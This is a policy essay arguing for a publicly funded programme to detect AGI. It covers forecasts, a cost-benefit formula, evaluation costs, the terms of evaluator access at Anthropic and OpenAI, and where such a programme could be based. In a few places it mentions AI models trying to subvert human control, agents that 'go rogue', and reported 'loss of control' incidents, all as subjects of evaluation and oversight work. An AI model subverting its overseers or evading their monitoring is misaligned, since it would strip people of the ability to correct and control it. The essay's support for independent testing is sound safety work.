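Someone has to pay the people who write hidden test questions, check a company's claim and study a candidate system for a year. Companies, charities and a few governments already fund parts of this work. The case for a dedicated programme rests on five premises:

1. AGI has a real chance of arriving while the programme is running.
2. Its arrival would have large consequences.
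3. Present efforts fall short.
4. Organised research would improve decisions.
5. The gain would exceed the cost.

### Testing the premises

Forecasts give the first premise moderate support. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which Sarma and colleagues point out was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with good records, gave about a 28 per cent chance of AGI or something comparable by 2030. However, experts have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, and 2047 was 24 years away at the time. When Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions, the experts' forecasts looked no different from anyone else's. But a 10 per cent chance of AGI within ten years would be enough for the premise, and no forecaster's record is good enough to rule that out.

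The second premise is true under some definitions of AGI and doubtful under others, so anyone making the argument has to keep to one definition. By the standard of Chen, Belkin and colleagues, AGI existed before GPT-6 Astra, and most people's lives went on as before. The full automation of labour would change almost everything, but the surveyed experts expected it much later. The argument works best with a definition between these two. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. According to the report, such systems could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and would affect economic growth, military power and international stability.

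The third premise is weaker than it was when Begoli and Sadovnik complained in 2025 that universities lacked resources. Independent evaluators have since raised much more money, and some now work inside the leading companies. RAND has a *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which runs research projects, games and meetings for officials. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND says it wants to avoid being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". But nobody is responsible for checking whether a particular system is AGI, which is why no one had measured Astra on Google DeepMind's ten faculties when executives announced that AGI was here.

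A research programme improves decisions only if it answers questions that someone has to decide, such as whether to delay a release. A US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and, by scoring the forecasts, found people and methods that did much better than the rest. But Sarma and colleagues say that officials have rarely made much use of forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event which action would change it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. This is a good reason to fund research on testing, but it also means that a programme could spend years producing unreliable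 results.

For the last premise, let p be the chance that AGI arrives during the programme, H the avoidable harm if people handle it badly, r the share of that harm the programme would prevent, and C its cost. The programme is worthwhile if

p × H × r > C

Suppose the programme costs $50 million a year for ten years, or $500 million in all, and p is 10 per cent. If H is $1 trillion, a little under 1 per cent of a year's world output, the programme pays for itself by preventing 0.5 per cent of the harm. But if H is put at $100 trillion, preventing the same share justifies spending $50 billion, and nobody can check the figure for H. Sarma and colleagues themselves object that this reasoning can defend almost any amount of precaution.

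The estimate of r has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how much harm this kind of research prevents. r also includes only what the programme adds to existing work, and each extra dollar probably adds less than the one before. The first $50 million would pay for hidden tests that do not exist yet, while the tenth $50 million might only reduce those tests' margins of error. The calculation therefore supports a modest programme with a review after a year or two.

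### Preparing too little and too much

Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of two mistakes. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials may have to make rules in a hurry. If governments prepare in the 2020s and AGI does not arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for trained staff, test facilities and monitoring, all of which they can use on other AI systems in the meantime.

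The harms of preparing too much are harder to see. Money spent preparing for AGI is unavailable for present problems. Premature rules can favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, over small ones. They can also discourage people from sharing models openly or stop useful projects before they start, and nobody can count the inventions lost this way.

Most of these costs come from regulation, so a research programme avoids them unless its findings lead to bad rules. It still has to justify its funding and staff. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that would be useful under many timelines, such as technical staff in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They admit that if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some company leaders expect, most of their proposals will come too late.

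### Could a programme do harm?

If the programme made a bad outcome more likely, r would be negative. The programme might do this by speeding up AI development, since a good test shows developers what their models cannot do and gives them a score to raise. Forecasts can have a similar effect. Moore's Law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip, then became a target that chip companies felt they had to meet.

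A recent case shows that the companies take this worry seriously, at least when doing so serves their interests. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted a lot of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

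A programme can reduce this risk by publishing scores but keeping the questions, and any methods for raising the scores, private. A score alone probably helps developers little, because they already test their own models and know, for example, that long-term memory is a weakness. The programme should not pay anyone to fix that weakness.

The programme could also lend weight to company claims. Having a model "under independent study for AGI" is good publicity for a developer whatever the researchers conclude, and investors may act before the study ends. The programme could require developers to agree not to quote unfinished results, and could publish a verdict of "not established" as prominently as any other. It could also examine every model above a certain size on a fixed schedule, which would probably help the most because being examined would no longer suggest that a model might be AGI.

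People who work on present harms object that AGI research would take money from problems such as biased hiring software or chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. A government can fund both, but a foundation with a fixed budget often has to choose, and both kinds of research need the few people who can test AI systems well. The programme could share its laboratories and its legal rights of access with researchers who study present harms. It could also use new money. For example, a levy of 0.01 per cent on the $725 billion of capital spending that four technology companies planned for 2026 would raise $72.5 million a year.

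### Money, computing power and people

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body for testing leading AI models, with a budget of about £66 million a year compared with $10 million for its US counterpart, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025, which is about three and a half years of spending at that rate. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

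The same British budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Charities and private donors also fund this work. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the US agency's reported annual budget.

These sums are large for research but tiny by the AI industry's standards. The UK institute's annual budget, about $89 million, equals roughly one hour of the four companies' planned capital spending. This comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because most of that spending goes on data centres, which a test laboratory does not need to build. None of these bodies spends its whole budget on AGI, as they also study hacking, biological weapons and other dangers.

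The gap in computing power is a bigger problem for universities than for national laboratories. Stanford University's Marlowe cluster, which is large for a university, began with 248 Nvidia chips, while according to Jensen Huang, OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train Astra. Frontier, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, has nearly 38,000 AMD chips, though they are older and shared with many other scientists. Frontier could run a very large model for a study if the developer provided the weights.

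Universities have also lost researchers to industry. Stanford's AI Index reported that 71 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, and 20 per cent in universities. In 2011 the shares were about equal.

How much does it cost to evaluate one leading model? Developers and evaluators rarely publish a full figure. Here is an estimate for the minimal battery described earlier:

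| Item | Assumption | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 30,000 answers at $1 each | $30,000 |
| Writing the questions | 2,000 at $300 each | $600,000 |
| Human baseline | 1,000 people for seven hours at $40 an hour | $280,000 |
| Staff | Six people for four months, at $300,000 per person per year | $600,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.5 million** |

Running the model is the cheapest part of an evaluation, although long games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 could change that. Questions and human testers are expensive because evaluators must keep replacing questions that developers may have seen and testing the new ones on people. If the programme could run models on its own machines, it could reuse the questions and save more than half the cost.

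At this price, METR's $71 million would pay for 47 evaluations, so a government or large charity could afford to test every leading model. Persuading the developers to give researchers access is much harder.

### How researchers get access

Researchers who have no agreement with a company have to use its public products, and the company may close their accounts or sue them if they look for faults. At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers called for "safe harbours", which would legally protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. People who look for security holes in ordinary software already have some protection of this kind. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected to the standard practice where "companies write their own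 tests and they grade themselves". Safe harbours would help researchers study a public chatbot, but would not give them access to an unreleased model.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". By late November both companies had made agreements with evaluators, on quite different terms.

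Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a project at OpenAI on 16 November. These are the main terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, model architecture and privileged legal documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
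| What they study | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material whose effect Apollo can explain |

The details of the METR agreement in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

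At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

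Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. The evidence supports him. Apollo can use what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Another assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If so, that would raise doubts about Goodfire's independence, even though it turned the offer down.

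Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a promise of open conversations is less useful if employees think they could be fired for having them.

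Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports. Even without that right, a company can decline to invite back evaluators whose reports it dislikes.

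Companies also have a security reason to be careful about sharing model weights or training records with outsiders. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its computers, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anyone who wants a developer's weights or training records will have to protect them about as well as the developer does, which costs money.

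A more basic limitation for an AGI programme is that the work reported under these agreements doesn't require evaluators to find out whether a model has a human adult's range of abilities. OpenAI says its first assessments cover safeguards and alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that the fourth assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. An AGI programme would have to negotiate separately for access to test a model's range of abilities, or get that access by law.

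The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand access to AI models. American evaluators currently depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would change this by setting up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most powerful models would have to provide code, training data and weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they released a model without taking part.

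Courts can also force companies to hand over documents. Elon Musk's case revealed OpenAI's contractual definition of AGI, and California has sued the company over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". But lawyers choose documents to win a case, and they may get them years after the model has been retired.

### Where should the programme be based?

A research programme is easiest to start at a university or small institute. Cogito Machina, the Stockholm project that Hattiangadi leads, has funding from a Wallenberg foundation and asks six questions, including what AGI is, what it would mean for AGI to emerge, and whether current or near-future systems have it. A philosopher can make progress on the first two with very little equipment, but finding out whether a particular unreleased model has AGI takes access and computing power that such a project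 is unlikely to have. The great advantage of such a project is that no AI company or government has to approve its conclusions.

A national laboratory or institute would have more money, secure buildings and perhaps legal powers. Oak Ridge, for example, belongs to the US Department of Energy, which would run the tests under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But governments have their own conflicts of interest. They want their companies to win, and may prefer to keep an unwelcome finding secret. They can also come to depend on AI companies. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) notes that Britain's new AI biosecurity initiative, which has £165 million of public money, will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

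CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows how countries can share a facility too expensive for any one of them. Its member states contribute according to their income, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI laboratory run this way could afford a large computing centre, and no single country would control it. If it built its own models, it would have perfect access to them but also an interest in declaring them AGI. A laboratory that only tested models would still need companies to cooperate or governments to compel them.

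An international laboratory like CERN would also take a long time to set up. Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, CERN's convention came into force in 1954, and its first accelerator started in 1957. By comparison, the time horizon of the best AI models grew about 200-fold in less than three years.

In 2025 an expert panel led by Jerome Glenn proposed a global AGI observatory. The panel was writing for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents. The observatory would track research relevant to AGI and warn member states early about dangers. It could give countries without AI companies a source of information that neither the US nor the Chinese government controls. However, if the important models are kept private, the observatory could see little of them directly, and it would have to rely on what companies and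 national institutes sent it.

The table also includes independent non-profits, such as METR and Apollo, because they currently have the best access. All the judgements are estimates.

| Home | Money | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University project | Low | Public and open models | High | Starts within months but grows slowly |
| Non-profit evaluator | Medium | Best so far, but only by invitation | Good, though it needs to be invited back | Months |
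| National institute | High | Voluntary now, could become a legal right | Good towards companies, weaker towards its own government | One to two years |
| International laboratory | Highest | Needs a treaty or its own models | High if many states share control | Five years or more |
| UN observatory | Probably low | Whatever others send it | Good towards companies, but states may press it | Two years or more |

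A national institute is the best main home for the programme because it alone could plausibly have enough money and a legal right of access within two years. Ministers could interfere with it, so it should pay universities in other countries to repeat its most important tests, and its founding law should let the director publish without permission. Non-profits could start the work now and continue as contractors. The observatory would be useful later for publishing comparable results from several countries, but an international laboratory is too slow to depend on.

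### What RAND thinks researchers should study

Sarma and colleagues end with a research agenda in five parts:

- *Attack the forecasting models.* Independent teams would change a model's assumptions to see which of them move the date. For example, one model that estimates the computing power AGI would need from the human brain and evolution gave a median of about 2040, while another, which uses trends in how AI models improve with size, gives about 2033.
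- *Run forecasting tournaments.* Forecasters would answer questions that become checkable within six to 24 months. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and people with strong forecasting records underestimated progress on a mathematics test. The AI researchers did better in the second year, but the others kept underestimating.
- *Keep measuring abilities.* Governments and charities would pay for constantly renewed tests as infrastructure, with steady funding in place of one-off grants.
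- *Study how AI spreads through the economy.* A model can do well on tests and still not help at work. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, which may partly reflect the time needed to learn them.
- *Build early-warning systems.* If AGI is close, analysts might have to combine companies' records of automated research with many other fast-changing signals, as financial traders do.

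This agenda is more about predicting AGI than recognising it. Only its work on measuring abilities would directly help a panel decide whether a system qualifies. A detection programme would give that work the most money and add research on human baselines, memory over months, groups of agents and whether systems might have experiences. It would need much less work on forecasting when AGI will arrive, since a government with good measurements and triggers can act without knowing the date in advance.

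### A programme for $50 million a year

The plan below is for a national institute that tests five leading models a year. All figures are estimates in millions of dollars, based on a cost of $300,000 a year per employee, including overheads.

| Work | Staff | Pay | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and running tests | 25 | 7.5 | 5.0 for questions and human testers | 12.5 |
| Statistics and human baselines | 10 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
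| Three teams inside developers | 18 | 5.4 | – | 5.4 |
| Long studies of candidate systems | 12 | 3.6 | 10.0 for computing | 13.6 |
| Indicators and forecasts | 7 | 2.1 | – | 2.1 |
| Security, law and administration | 8 | 2.4 | 3.0 for secure machines | 5.4 |
| University grants | – | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Replication by outsiders | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **80** | **24.0** | **26.0** | **50.0** |

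The computing budget would rent about 460 advanced chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each. This is enough to study open models and run some experiments on a developer's model, but far too little to train a leading model, which the programme should not do. The university grants could pay for 30 projects at $200,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is similar in scale, offering £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*).

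The money should come from a levy or a public budget, fixed for five years so that nobody can cut it in response to an unwelcome finding. Speaking to CNBC about evaluators, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Another option is to pool contributions. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million backed by the British government, Canadian institutions, charities, Amazon and Anthropic. A pool prevents any one company from choosing its own evaluator, provided that no contributor has a say in which models the programme tests or when. A compulsory levy is safer than a pool because a company cannot threaten to withdraw it.

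In its first year the programme should deliver the following:

1. *By month 3:* signed agreements with at least two developers, published in full apart from security details. They should cover the exact model, its records, private interviews with staff, and the right to publish.
2. *By month 4:* a definition of AGI with pass marks for each ability, before anyone has seen any results.
3. *By month 6:* 2,000 private questions, results from 1,000 adults, and the first quarterly report on indicators.
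4. *By month 9:* full profiles of three leading models, with every failed run.
5. *By month 10:* a report from outsiders whom the programme has paid to cheat on its tests, for example by training a small model on similar questions.
6. *By month 12:* profiles of two more models, a repeat of the most important results at a foreign university, and a drill in which officials respond to an imaginary claim of AGI.

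Outside reviewers should then decide whether the programme continues. They should close or redesign it if fewer than two developers have given it real access, or if its scores do not predict how well models do on unfamiliar work. They should also ask officials which decisions the results have changed. If there are none, the next $50 million would probably do more good elsewhere.
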